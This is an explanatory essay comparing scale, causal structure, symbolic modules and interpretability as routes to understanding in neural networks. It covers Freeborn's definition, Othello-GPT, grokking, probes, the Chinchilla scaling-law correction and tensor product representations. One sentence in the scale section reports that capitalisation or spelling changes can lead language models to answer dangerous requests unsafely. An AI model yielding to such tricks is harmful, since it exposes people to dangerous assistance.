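# Four routes to understanding in learned systems: scale, causal structure, symbolic modules and interpretability constraints

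## What counts as understanding in a learned system

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, which engineers fit to examples instead of setting by hand. Neural networks now write text and software, classify images and predict the shapes of proteins. But their competence is uneven, and a system can outdo people at a difficult task yet fail at one most people find easy. A common explanation is that ordinary training produces many local rules, each reliable for some inputs, rather than a few general ones. People who build these systems disagree about the remedy. Some would train larger networks on more data. Others would build in knowledge of cause and effect, join the network to software that works on explicit symbols, or restrict the network during training so that people can understand how it works.

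Comparing these remedies requires some idea of what a machine must do to count as understanding something. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, the philosopher Freeborn (2026) proposes a definition meant for machines as well as people. That definition is the starting point here, though other accounts compete with it.

### Training, and what it leaves open

A network takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by adjustable weights, adds constants, and then bends the result. The usual bend, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Training needs pairs of inputs x and desired outputs y, and it needs a loss, a number for how far the network's answers fall from the desired ones. A common choice is the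 mean squared error:

L(θ) = (1/n) Σ (f_θ(x_i) − y_i)²

Here θ stands for all the parameters, n for the number of examples and f_θ(x) for the network's answer to x. Gradient descent, the standard training method, shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. A large language model is trained the same way on text. The input is a passage and the target is the next word or word fragment (a "token"). The loss is higher when the model assigns the true next token a low probability.

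This routine contains no rules, causes or concepts. Freeborn points out that a ReLU network computes a literal patchwork, a function made of flat pieces joined at their edges. We can't conclude much about understanding from that alone, because flat pieces can follow a real shape. He trained a network with 4,481 parameters on values, at points in space, of a formula that equals zero exactly on the surface of a doughnut. The surface he recovered from the network had one hole, as a doughnut does, although no training example carried any information about holes.

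A network can fit its training data just by memorising it. Zhang and colleagues showed in 2017 that networks can fit randomly assigned labels perfectly, while the same architectures do well on new cases when the labels are real. So we can't tell from zero training error whether a network has memorised particular examples or generalised, by extracting a regularity that covers unseen ones. Engineers therefore keep back some examples as a test. This catches plain memorising but not a rule that holds only in the place the data came from, because the test examples usually come from the same place. Such a rule can fail under distribution shift, when the cases a system meets differ from those it trained on. Gary Marcus gave a simple example in 2018. He trained a small network to return whatever number it received, using only even numbers, and it worked on nearby even numbers but gave nonsense for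 odd ones.

Freeborn makes the line between memorising and generalising precise with an idea from information theory. Let L(D) be the length of the shortest plain listing of the data D, L(H) the length of a description of some hypothesis H, and L(D | H) the length of whatever remains to be spelled out once H is given. The hypothesis compresses the data if

L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D).

A lookup table gains nothing by this measure because it grows with every new example, while a real rule stays the same size. Compression is still not enough for him, because a classifier that recognises an object by its usual background also compresses the training data, even though it has learned the background instead of the object.

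Nanda and colleagues (2023) observed a small network move from memorising to generalising. They trained it on addition modulo 113, which keeps the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so that 55 + 71 gives 13. Accuracy on the training sums soon reached 100 percent, while accuracy on withheld sums stayed low. After about 10,000 passes through the data, accuracy on the withheld sums rose sharply to nearly 100 percent, a delayed jump known as grokking. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain that the network learned to treat each number as a rotation around a circle with 113 steps. It adds the two rotations and scores every candidate answer c by a quantity of the form cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which peaks at the right remainder. One cosine is nearly flat at its peak, so 12 and 14 would score almost as well as 13. The network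 therefore adds up five such curves with different frequencies k, so that their high scores for wrong answers cancel.

The jump came only when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights that favours simpler solutions. Weight decay is an example of an inductive bias, which is anything in the architecture, training or data format that makes some solutions easier to learn than others. Many functions fit any finite set of examples equally well, and inductive biases determine which one a network learns.

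### Freeborn's definition

On Freeborn's account a system understands some property of a target (the legal moves in a game, say, or the number of undecayed atoms in a sample) to the extent that it meets four conditions:

1. Some part of the system works as an adequate model of the target.
2. That internal model tracks the property systematically, without having memorised it.
3. Stable links, which he calls bridge principles, connect the parts of the model to parts of the target.
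4. The system can use the model to derive at least approximate predictions about the property.

He calls this systematic understanding. His clearest case is Othello-GPT, a small language model that Li and colleagues trained to predict the next move in records of Othello, a board game in which each move can flip many of the opponent's discs. The training data contained only sequences of moves, without the rules or any picture of the board. The network still proposes legal moves with high accuracy, even in games from a quarter of the game tree that the experimenters had kept out of training. Something inside it tracks the position on the board (conditions one and two), a fixed convention ties each token to a square (condition three), and the network uses that internal position when it predicts (condition four).

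"Adequate" here means adequate for a purpose, so a model that simplifies or distorts can still qualify. Under the third and fourth conditions, links count only if they are fixed when the system goes into use, operate automatically and contribute to its competence, so an observer cannot add them afterwards to explain a success. The system that understands is therefore usually a whole pipeline, which includes the trained network and the software that encodes inputs and decodes outputs.

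Freeborn himself has some difficulty keeping to this distinction. In the doughnut example, he first treats the software that extracts the surface and counts its holes as part of the system, but then a footnote describes the extraction as a tool of the human investigator. On the second reading, the network contains the right shape but derives nothing about holes. The same question about where the system ends arises for any network that has outside tools.

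He separates several kinds of understanding, which differ in how the model relates to its target.

Structural understanding requires the model to preserve the relevant relations in the target. A student who uses the equation dN/dt = −λN to follow a sample of radioactive barium has this kind of understanding, because the rate of decay in the equation depends on the remaining amount just as it does, on average, in the sample. Reductive understanding requires deriving the property from something more fundamental, as Newton did when he derived Kepler's elliptical orbits from a law of force. Causal understanding requires correct predictions about interventions, which are changes that somebody makes from outside the system. The notation do(X = x) marks an intervention that sets X to x. A storm is more probable when a barometer is falling, so P(storm | low reading) is high, but pushing the needle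 down by hand does not bring a storm, so P(storm | do(low reading)) is no higher than P(storm). Freeborn describes causal understanding but does not develop it, which is a gap because one of the proposed remedies aims at this kind of understanding.

Understanding can also be symbolic or tacit, independently of these distinctions. It is symbolic when it takes an explicit form that others can inspect and correct, such as an equation, and tacit otherwise. A physicist who catches a ball, for example, relies on some internal model of its flight without solving equations. Freeborn counts tacit understanding as genuine and suspects that most human understanding is tacit. The traditional scientific ideal is more demanding. It requires understanding to be symbolic and reductive, and also unifying, so that a few principles cover many cases and evidence for one part of the theory supports the rest.

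### Fractured understanding

Networks often meet the four conditions, Freeborn argues, and seldom come near the scientific ideal. He calls this the Fractured Understanding Hypothesis, and he lists five forms the fracture takes:

- Symbolic misalignment: the network's internal variables are not the natural variables of the subject. Othello-GPT encodes discs as "mine" and "yours", where a person would write down black and white.
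- Non-reducibility: a collection of locally effective mappings stands in for a small set of principles. Language models have been found to add numbers with a bag of separate heuristics.
- Local fracturing: a trivial change carries an input over an internal boundary, and a different piece of the function takes over. An image classifier might change its answer when someone shifts the picture by a few pixels.
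- Proxy dependence: the network relies on something that accompanies the target only in the training data. A classifier might identify cows by the grass behind them.
- Representational fragmentation: factors that are separate in the world lie spread over many units and mixed together. If the units that carry an object's size also carry its colour, nobody can adjust one and leave the other alone.

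"Non-reducibility" is a slightly misleading label. Freeborn defines reduction as derivation from a more fundamental basis, but under this heading he describes a lack of unification. Unification doesn't require reduction, since a single compact empirical law unifies many cases and may not be derivable from anything more fundamental.

Patchwork is so common, he argues, partly because a network flexible enough to learn the general rule can also fit the data in many piecemeal ways. Patchwork is also easy to find, because gradient descent works by small local improvements and will usually find a cue that helps with many cases before a principle that would help with all of them. Finally, it is stable, because once a patchwork has brought the loss low enough, the training objective supplies little pressure to reorganise. Any further move toward a single general rule then has to come from an additional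 pressure such as weight decay.

Freeborn's argument is about tendencies, so it could hold despite many counterexamples. He supports it with four small worked examples and a reading of other people's experiments. Some of his own examples turned out well unified: the modular-addition network learned a single procedure for every pair of numbers. He declines to apply the framework to large language models yet, because one would first have to ask whether they understand language, and only then whether that gives them any understanding of the world. The hypothesis is useful because he lists conditions that researchers can vary. He expects the patchwork to give way when there is pressure toward simplicity, the domain has a simple rule, and the architecture can express that rule.

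### Three tests

Scores on standard exams cannot settle whether a system is a patchwork. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes a doctor who consults a model about a puzzling patient. A score of 95 percent on a diagnosis benchmark would reassure her somewhat, but a model can reach that score with shortcuts, and she asked for help precisely because the case was unusual. She might look up how the model did on similar cases, but which cases are similar depends on the causes of the disease, which she is trying to find out. Researchers have three better methods, each with its own limitations.

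One test of understanding is to change what should not matter and see whether the answer holds. Freeborn writes the requirement as p̂(ω) ≈ p̂(π(ω)), meaning that the system's prediction for a situation ω should stay about the same after any alteration π that leaves the relevant structure intact, such as new lighting in a photograph or new names in a logic puzzle. A failure is good evidence that the system depends on something irrelevant. A pass covers only the alterations tested, and it is not evidence of understanding by itself, since a system that gave the same answer to every question would also pass. The test also assumes that the experimenter knows which features are irrelevant, and Freeborn grants that this judgment depends on one's interests.

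The converse check is to change a detail that should matter. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, discuss a well-known test from psychology in which a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and the subject has to say what she believes is inside. Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so that she could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5, an early chat model that passed the original version, often still attributed the false belief to her. These errors could reflect a memorised story, but Pi and colleagues later found that many of them disappeared when the text spelled out what transparency implies. This suggests that the model had a weak grasp of transparent bags and a better grasp of beliefs. Failing Ullman's version therefore does not establish which kind of understanding a model lacks.

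The second instrument is the probe, a small separate model that researchers train, after the network is finished, to read some quantity from the network's internal activity. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes a score w · x + b from the activity x and checks whether the result is positive. Li and colleagues trained probes to read the state of each Othello square. Linear probes for black and white did badly. Nonlinear probes brought the error down to 1.7 percent, but failed on a network with random, untrained weights. Nanda and colleagues then trained linear probes to classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty", and these recovered the board almost perfectly. The earlier linear probes had done badly because they were trained on the wrong variables, so a probe's failure is only weak evidence that the network lacks the information.

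A successful probe shows that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it. Beckmann and Queloz report a sceptic's comparison with a climate simulation. A suitable classifier could locate jet streams in the simulation's numbers, even though the program has no variable for jet streams and nobody would say it understands them. This objection is weaker for simpler probes, because a linear probe can do little of the computation itself.

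To find out whether a network uses information, one has to intervene by altering its internal activity and watching the output. Li and colleagues edited Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board so that a disc changed colour while the record of moves stayed the same. The network's predictions shifted to moves that were legal on the edited board. This worked even for positions that no legal game can reach, which is hard to explain if the network had only memorised games. Templeton and colleagues ran a comparable experiment on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic, using a direction in its internal activity that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in pictures. When they forced activity along that direction to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge.

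Intervention gives the strongest evidence of the three, but only about the cases tried. Ten times the normal maximum is far from ordinary operation. Othello-GPT seems to rely less on its internal board in the last moves of a game, perhaps because simpler rules of thumb suffice by then. Negative results are even harder to interpret. Queloz and Beckmann stress that language models often have several mechanisms for one task, so when an experimenter disables one, others can compensate. An unchanged output therefore does not show that the disabled part was not being used.

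### Tiers, voices and sceptics

Beckmann and Queloz classify understanding by what a network connects, whereas Freeborn classifies it by how a model relates to its target. On their lowest tier, conceptual understanding, a network links the many appearances of one thing, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, under a single internal feature. State-of-the-world understanding connects features into facts. Some of these facts are fixed in training, such as the sport Michael Jordan played, while the network updates others as it runs, such as the position on an Othello board. Principled understanding, the highest tier, connects many facts through a compact procedure that generates them. Their example is a network that does modular addition by rotating around circles. The procedure is fixed when training ends, so they call this understanding crystallised and distinguish it from the fluid ability to work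 out a new principle on the spot.

The two schemes fit together fairly well. Modular addition is at the top of one and is the most unified of Freeborn's cases in the other. The tiers add a natural way to say that a single model understands one question at the highest tier and answers the next by rote. Beckmann and Queloz think this is usual for language models, which they describe as a "motley mix of mechanisms".

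In their later paper, the same two philosophers object to the word "fractured". They say it suggests a lost unity, whereas parallel mechanisms can make a system faster, sturdier and more accurate. They prefer "polyphonic", and locate understanding in sound mechanisms that the model reliably uses and that control its output. The objection is partly about wording. The substantive question is whether having many mechanisms is itself a weakness, and the answer probably depends on whether they fail together. Several independent routes to an answer are a safeguard, but several shortcuts that depend on the same accident of the training data offer no more protection than one.

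Another camp denies that such systems understand anything. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which describes the field as deeply divided, traces the argument to John Searle's Chinese Room of 1980, in which a person who knows no Chinese follows a rule book for manipulating Chinese symbols and produces fitting replies without understanding them. Stevan Harnad recast this in 1990 as the symbol-grounding problem. Someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary only gets from symbols to other symbols, and at some point a symbol has to connect with something outside language. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the idea to language models in 2020 with an octopus that taps the cable between two islanders, learns the patterns in their messages and takes one islander's place. The octopus can manage small talk, but it is exposed as an impostor when the other islander asks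 for help against a bear.

This literature conflates two claims that need different answers. One is a claim about mechanism, that language models only match surface statistics, as a gigantic lookup table would. This claim is empirical. Othello-GPT and the modular-addition network are evidence that training can produce more than surface matching, though neither shows what a large commercial model does on a given question. Keller and Eisenmann add that sceptics who argue from the simplicity of next-token prediction misunderstand optimisation, since a simple objective can require complex methods.

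The other claim is about meaning, and no probe will refute it. Searle could accept every finding about internal boards and still say that nobody in the room understands Chinese. A familiar reply is that the room as a whole does, and Freeborn's definition allows this because the agent can be the entire system. But his position rests partly on the assumption that an internal state can be about something because of its role in prediction and action, and he says he is not analysing the everyday concept of understanding. A sceptic about grounding can accept that all four of his conditions describe a system and still decline to say that it understands.

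Queloz and Beckmann answer that people who give up the word "understanding" will end up bringing it back. A doctor who speaks only of pattern-matching still has to separate patterns that follow the causes of a disease from those that merely echo medical prose, which is the distinction between understanding and parroting. The example shows that the distinction is indispensable, though not that "understanding" is the right name for it. We need only the distinction to choose among remedies.

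### The four routes

Scaling means improving a general learning method by adding parameters, data or computation, expecting that with enough cases, general rules will work better than piecemeal solutions. Building in causal structure means giving the network variables and dependencies that determine the effects of an intervention, which prevents it from learning many piecemeal solutions. A neuro-symbolic hybrid joins a network to a component that works on explicit symbols, such as a logic program, a planner or a proof checker, so that part of the system can apply general rules that are already exact. An interpretability constraint restricts training to make the network's computation readable, for instance by forcing most of its connections to zero, so that people can see piecemeal solutions and correct them.

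## The case for scale

The case for scale rests mainly on the history of AI. Richard Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) reviews seventy years of research and concludes that general methods that exploit computation have far outperformed methods that exploit what researchers know about a problem. Sutton's explanation is that the price of computation falls exponentially, but researchers tend to plan as if they will always have the computer they have now. Adding human knowledge helps at first because it is one of the few ways to improve a program on a fixed computer. A few years later, far more computation is available, but the added knowledge has made the program too complicated to take advantage of it.

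He gives four examples. In chess, the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search through possible moves, while most researchers had been trying to capture how people understand the game. Go followed the same course twenty years later, but its programs also used self-play, learning to estimate how good a position is by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical models beat programs built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract, first in a competition in the 1970s and then across the field. In computer vision, researchers replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and shapes with neural networks.

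The vision example fits poorly with Sutton's own advice. He tells researchers not to build in ideas about space, objects or symmetries, but he grants that modern vision networks use convolution, which applies the same small filter at every position in an image. Convolution builds in a symmetry because it assumes that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. His examples therefore support building in very little, but they don't show that researchers should build in nothing. He also chose the four examples himself, all of them successes, and two are games that a computer can simulate perfectly.

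### Sutton on language models

In November 2025, Sutton told Nature that the lesson of his essay still applies and that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake" (reprinted in Scientific American as *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*). The essay claimed that search and learning beat hand-built knowledge. As the article notes, people often cite it to argue that ever-larger neural networks are the best path to general intelligence. That is a separate claim, and Sutton does not think larger language models will suffice.

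Sutton explained why in an interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published as *Richard Sutton* (September 2025). He distinguished a language model, which learns what a person would say in a given situation, from a world model, which predicts what will happen and lets an agent check those predictions against what does happen. Patel objected that next-token prediction already works like this, because the network guesses and adjusts when it is wrong. Sutton replied that the next token is the model's own action, not the world's response to it. Patel also pointed to models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad after reinforcement learning. Sutton thinks mathematics is a special case, because the consequences of assumptions can be worked out by computation alone, while the consequences of acting in the physical world have to be learned by acting.

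Richard Sutton described language models as a way of using massive computation and also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models, which would be another example of the bitter lesson.

Anna Rogers builds on that remark in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (2026). She distinguishes two readings of Sutton. The "soft" reading is that approaches relying on human knowledge have historically lost to those relying on computation, and the "hard" reading is that scale is all anyone needs. She doubts that language models support even the soft reading. A Go program can generate unlimited games of uniform quality without human effort, but somebody has to write each text. In her view, engineers who select training data to suit particular benchmarks are doing much the same thing as earlier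 engineers who wrote rules by hand, except that they supply hundreds of examples of each pattern. This covers common patterns, but language also has many rare ones, and nobody knows which of those a model has missed.

Rogers argues that if models wrote the missing text themselves, it could teach a format, such as what a summary looks like, but could not supply new facts. This seems right for facts about the world and less so for mathematics or programming, where a machine can check a generated answer. Her argument still leaves room for scale as a remedy, because if human text contains general rules, a larger network might well extract more of them. She does show that the success of language models isn't evidence that computation can replace human knowledge.

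### The scaling law

Advocates of larger models also have a quantitative argument. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 language models, ranging from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens of text. They found that a simple formula fitted the final loss:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain no matter how large N and D became. The other two terms are the loss added by having a finite network and a finite amount of text.

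The original constants in the Chinchilla scaling formula were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart and refitted the formula.

| Fit | E | A | B | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 1.69 | 406.4 | 410.7 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 2085.43 | 0.3478 | 0.3658 |

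Two mistakes explain most of the difference. Hoffmann's team rounded the exponent b from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens. They also averaged the fitting errors over the data points instead of summing them, which made the numbers so small that their optimisation software stopped too early. The team confirmed the second mistake.

The correction affects how one should spend a budget. Training computation is roughly proportional to N × D. At the best split, a one percent increase in N lowers the loss by as much as a one percent increase in D, so

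aA/N^a = bB/D^b.

The best N therefore grows with computation C as C^(b/(a+b)). The corrected exponents give a power of 0.51, so parameters and data should grow at about the same rate. The corrected fit implies about 20 tokens per parameter, while the uncorrected fit implied about 70. Hoffmann's team used about 20 for Chinchilla, their 70-billion-parameter model. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms that the practical guidance holds under various changes to the method. The individual constants are less reliable. The standard error on the corrected B is 1,293, more than half of B's value, and *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) points out that the grid of starting values in the fitting procedure is entirely heuristic.

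Suppose we make a network ten times larger and leave the data alone. With a = 0.34, the A term is multiplied by 10^(−0.34), or about 0.46, so it falls to 46 percent of its former value. (The corrected exponent gives 45 percent.) The total loss moves much less. For 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the corrected formula gives

1.817 + 0.082 + 0.075 = 1.974,

and ten times as many parameters bring this down to 1.929, a fall of about 2 percent. Such a small fall may still matter a great deal, because it averages over every token, including the many that are easy to predict and those that nobody could.

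The formula contains only N, D and the loss, so it gives no information about the internal form of the network. One network could reach a given loss with a few general rules, and another could reach the same loss with a very large number of local ones. Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed that a smooth curve can come from piecemeal learning, in which a network acquires separate skills in order of how often they are useful. If that frequency follows a power law, adding one skill after another produces a power law in the loss. A scaling law is therefore no evidence that larger models will predict in a more unified way, although it is good evidence that they will predict better.

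### Why compression might favour general rules

To connect lower loss to better understanding, advocates of scale usually argue from compression. If a model assigns probability p to the true next token, an ideal code based on the model can store that token in −log₂ p bits. The total loss is therefore the length of the compressed text, and a model that predicts better also compresses better.

We can put rough numbers into Freeborn's inequality, L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D), for a model of Chinchilla's size:

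- Storing 70 billion parameters at 16 bits each takes about 140 gigabytes. This is L(H).
- A loss of 1.974 is about 2.85 bits per token, so encoding 1.4 trillion tokens with the model's help takes about 500 gigabytes. This is L(D | H).
- Listing the same tokens plainly, from a vocabulary of 32,000, takes 15 bits each, or about 2.6 terabytes. This is L(D).

The model and the remainder together take up about a quarter of the space of the plain listing. The parameters alone have about one nineteenth of the space that a verbatim copy would need, so the network must have done well by exploiting regularities rather than storing everything.

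The regularities used to compress text need not be general rules. An ordinary file compressor also shrinks English text considerably, and nobody thinks it understands English. The argument for general rules also needs Freeborn's point that a lookup table grows with the data while a rule does not, so with enough data the rule must be the shorter description.

This argument has two gaps. First, ordinary training measures only the prediction error, L(D | H), and engineers fix the number of parameters in advance, so nothing directly penalizes the network for using a long description when a short one would do. Second, a larger network can store more special cases. If engineers keep to 20 training tokens per parameter, the capacity available per token doesn't shrink as models grow.

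In experiments, large networks often do better on new cases than this second worry suggests. Statistical theory once predicted that beyond a certain size networks would mostly memorise and do worse on new cases. Freeborn describes a different pattern that often occurs, called double descent. As networks grow, their error on new cases falls, rises around the size at which they can first fit the training data perfectly, and then falls again, so a larger network does not necessarily memorise more.

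Sutton rejects the compression argument. He told Patel that "gradient descent will not make you generalize well." In his view, gradient descent finds a solution to the problems in the training data, but when there are several, nothing in the algorithm selects the one that carries over to new cases. He thinks networks that do generalise do so because researchers kept adjusting them until they did.

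### A rule that replaced a table

The small network that learned addition modulo 113 is a good test of this disagreement because we know both the table and the rule. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. Each answer takes 7 bits, so a complete table takes about 11 kilobytes, while a programmer can write the rule in one short line. Nanda and colleagues trained their network on 30 percent of the sums. A table of those 3,830 answers would get every training sum right but wouldn't help with the other 8,900 or so, where a guess has a 1 in 113 chance of being right.

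The network switched from memorised answers to a general mechanism without any new data. Nanda and colleagues examined it throughout training and found that the change was gradual, even though accuracy jumped late. The general mechanism had been growing for thousands of passes alongside the memorised answers. Weight decay then removed the memorised part, which carried the larger penalty, and accuracy on the withheld sums rose sharply during this clean-up.

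The general mechanism combines five cosine curves using Fourier analysis, the mathematics of building patterns out of waves. A single curve of frequency 1 would give the correct answer a score of 1 and its immediate neighbours 0.998. Nanda and colleagues found curves with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Adding these with equal weight gives the correct answer a score of 5 and its immediate neighbours about −2.

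This is the clearest case of a network replacing a table with a rule because the rule needed smaller weights. But scale had little to do with it, since the network had one layer, the data stayed fixed, and the improvement came from long training with weight decay. Sutton could fairly add that a person chose the weight decay. The task also has an exact, very short rule, unlike most of what people write about.

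### A board that nobody described

Othello-GPT is closer to a language model, because it learned only by predicting the next item in a sequence. The compression argument applies to it differently. Sixty moves can be ordered in so many ways that no network could store a reply to each history. But many histories lead to the same board, and the legal moves depend only on the board and whose turn it is. The board has 64 squares with three possible states each, so about 101 bits can replace any history. Tracking the board therefore lets the network predict moves with far less storage.

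The amount of data seems to have mattered. Li and colleagues trained one copy of the network on 20 million artificially generated games, and its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 percent of the time. A copy trained on a much smaller collection of championship games predicted an illegal move 5.17 percent of the time. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the amount of data, because champions also play differently from a program that picks legal moves at random.

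Li and colleagues altered the network's internal board and compared its predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The unedited network averaged 2.68 errors per position, and the edit reduced this to 0.12. For boards that no legal game could produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

If Sutton means that imitation can never produce a model of anything but the imitated speaker, the Othello network is a counterexample, because it predicts moves from an internal model of a board it was never shown. But Sutton could reply, with good reason, that Othello moves determine the board completely, whereas a text determines very little about its author's situation, so a language model has much less to reconstruct the world from.

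### Symbols that nobody built in

Neither example shows what happens inside a large language model. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) looked inside such models for a way of representing how elements are arranged, which scale would have to produce to make hand-built symbols unnecessary. If a network represented a sentence by adding together one vector (a list of numbers) per word, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same total, because addition ignores order.

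A solution from cognitive science, the tensor product representation, gives every element (a "filler") a vector f and every position (a "role") a vector r. To put "cats" in the subject position, one multiplies each number in the vector for "cats" by each number in the vector for "subject", which yields a grid. The grids for all the pairs are added up, and a linear transformation turns the sum into the final vector:

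W(Σ f_i ⊗ r_i) + b

McCoy and colleagues test whether ordinary networks develop this structure on their own. They guess which roles a network might be using, fit the formula to the network's internal vectors, replace those vectors with the formula's output, and check whether the network still gives the right answers. On small networks that reverse lists of letters, the formula worked almost perfectly with roles that count positions from both ends of the list. It failed badly with a scheme that recorded only which letters were present, which shows that the formula cannot fit just anything.

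They then studied seven language models: Gemma-3-27b, GPT-2-XL, GPT-OSS-20b, Pythia-12b, Qwen3-14b, OLMo-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8b. In each, they took the vector for the full stop at the end of a list or sentence and trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the preceding words from it. The decoder did as well or better with the formula's version of the vector. This shows that the structure is present in all seven models, but because the decoder was new, it doesn't show that the models use it.

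McCoy and colleagues ran the full test only on GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI. They replaced its vectors for the varying part of the prompt, at all 25 layers, in six tasks covering arithmetic, syllogisms, Python code and rewriting English sentences. With the best set of roles, accuracy stayed within 2.36 percent of the original on every task. They also edited single elements. When the prompt contained −2 + 3 × −4, they changed the model's internal 3 to an 8, and it usually answered −34 instead of −14. In other edits they moved an adjective from a sentence's object to its subject, or a letter from one Python list to another. Across 31 types of edit, the model responded as intended 90.3 percent of the time on average.

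Finally, they checked whether the structure was just a separate code for each combination of word and position. They fitted the formula without some combinations, then tested it on those. The formula did much better than chance in five of the six tasks, but not in arithmetic.

These results are impressive, but they support scale less directly than they seem to. The small letter-reversing networks had the same kind of structure, so a large model isn't needed to produce it. The main experiments use only one model from each family, so they don't compare sizes within a family. The experimenters also had to supply the roles, in narrow tasks where they already knew what to look for. A formula that fits may contain more structure than the network does. McCoy and colleagues say explicitly that they described the vectors, not the process that computes them.

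McCoy and colleagues also point out a puzzle in their findings, which is that networks with this neat structure often handle new combinations poorly. In an experiment by Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen, networks that had met "hedgehog" only as the subject of a sentence often made errors when it appeared as the object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training may produce the neat structure only for combinations the network has already seen. If so, more data would help mainly by covering more combinations, and a network could look systematic because its training had included most of them.

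*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) reaches a more favourable verdict by looking at behaviour. It argues that large networks now combine familiar elements in new ways about as people do, when both are judged by the same standard. About 67 percent of the sentences GPT-2 generated had a grammatical structure found in none of its training sentences. Small networks trained from scratch on perfectly systematic data do not reliably behave systematically, so the paper credits both scale and meta-learning. In meta-learning, a network practises on many different tasks and so gets better at learning new ones. Predicting varied text can be this kind of practice.

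Griffiths and colleagues also point out that language models learn from trillions of words, while people need something like 10 to 100 million, and that models trained on that amount are much less impressive. On this reading, the extra data substitutes for the inductive biases that people start with. They note that much of the data comes from symbolic systems such as grammar, mathematics and programming languages, which is close to Rogers's point. Models therefore learn from symbols that people put into the text, even though nobody built symbols into the network.

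### The understanding that scale should produce

If the advocates are right, scale will produce understanding that is increasingly general but still tacit in Freeborn's sense. How much this would unify the patchwork depends on which of Freeborn's five forms of fracture we consider.

The case for scale predicts most boldly that more data will reduce non-reducibility, where a model relies on many separate tricks instead of a few principles. With enough data, a principle takes less capacity to represent than the tricks, so it should replace them, as it did in modular addition. Studies of how larger models handle maps and arithmetic give reasons to doubt this. Local fracturing, where a trivial change to the input flips the answer, should also become rarer as training covers more of the cases in between. But it has not disappeared, and Griffiths and colleagues report that changes in capitalisation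 or spelling can still lead a language model to respond unsafely to a dangerous request.

Proxy dependence is harder to fix with scale. To teach a classifier to ignore the grass behind cows, you need photographs of cows in other places, such as beaches, rather than a million more of cows on grass. Advocates of scale therefore have to assume that larger collections are also more varied. Sutton's alternative is a system that acts and observes the results, which could learn on its own that the grass is irrelevant.

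Symbolic misalignment should remain as networks grow, because ordinary training does not favor human variables. Othello-GPT represents discs as "mine" and "yours", which is useful for finding legal moves, and training a larger network would not favor a switch to black and white.

Representational fragmentation should also remain at the level of individual neurons, since large networks store many features across the same units. It may do less damage than Freeborn suggests. He worries that nobody can adjust one factor in such a network without changing the others. But McCoy and colleagues usually changed just one element of what a vector represented, even though each edit changed every number in the vector.

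## The case for building in causal structure

Two mechanisms can produce exactly the same data and still respond differently when somebody interferes with them, so a network could not tell them apart from that data alone, however much it had. This is a limit on scale, whose advocates expect a network that compresses enough data to find the rules behind it. Telling the mechanisms apart requires something else, such as an experiment or an assumption about what causes what. Advocates of causal structure want engineers to build such assumptions into the network.

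### Seeing, doing and imagining otherwise

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at UCLA, sorts questions about causes into three levels. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define each level formally:

- Seeing, P(y | x): what does a symptom tell us about a disease?
- Doing, P(y | do(x)): if I take an aspirin, will my headache go away?
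- Imagining otherwise, P(y_x | x′, y′): I took an aspirin and my headache went away, but would it have gone anyway? The expression stands for the probability that Y would have been y if X had been x, given that X was in fact x′ and Y was y′.

A structural causal model answers all three kinds of question. It consists of background variables U, which come from outside the model, a probability distribution over them, the variables V that the model describes, and one function for each variable in V:

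v_i ← f_i(pa_i, u_i)

Here pa_i stands for the direct causes of v_i (its "parents"). To work out the effect of do(X = x), we replace the function for X with the constant x and leave every other function unchanged.

A small example shows how observing a variable differs from setting it. In model A, X is a fair coin, and Y copies X nine times in ten and takes the opposite value otherwise. In model B, a hidden fair coin Z determines X, and Y copies Z nine times in ten.

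| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| P(X=1, Y=1) and P(X=0, Y=0) | 0.45 each | 0.45 each |
| P(X=1, Y=0) and P(X=0, Y=1) | 0.05 each | 0.05 each |
| P(Y=1 \| X=1) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| P(Y=1 \| do(X=1)) | 0.9 | 0.5 |

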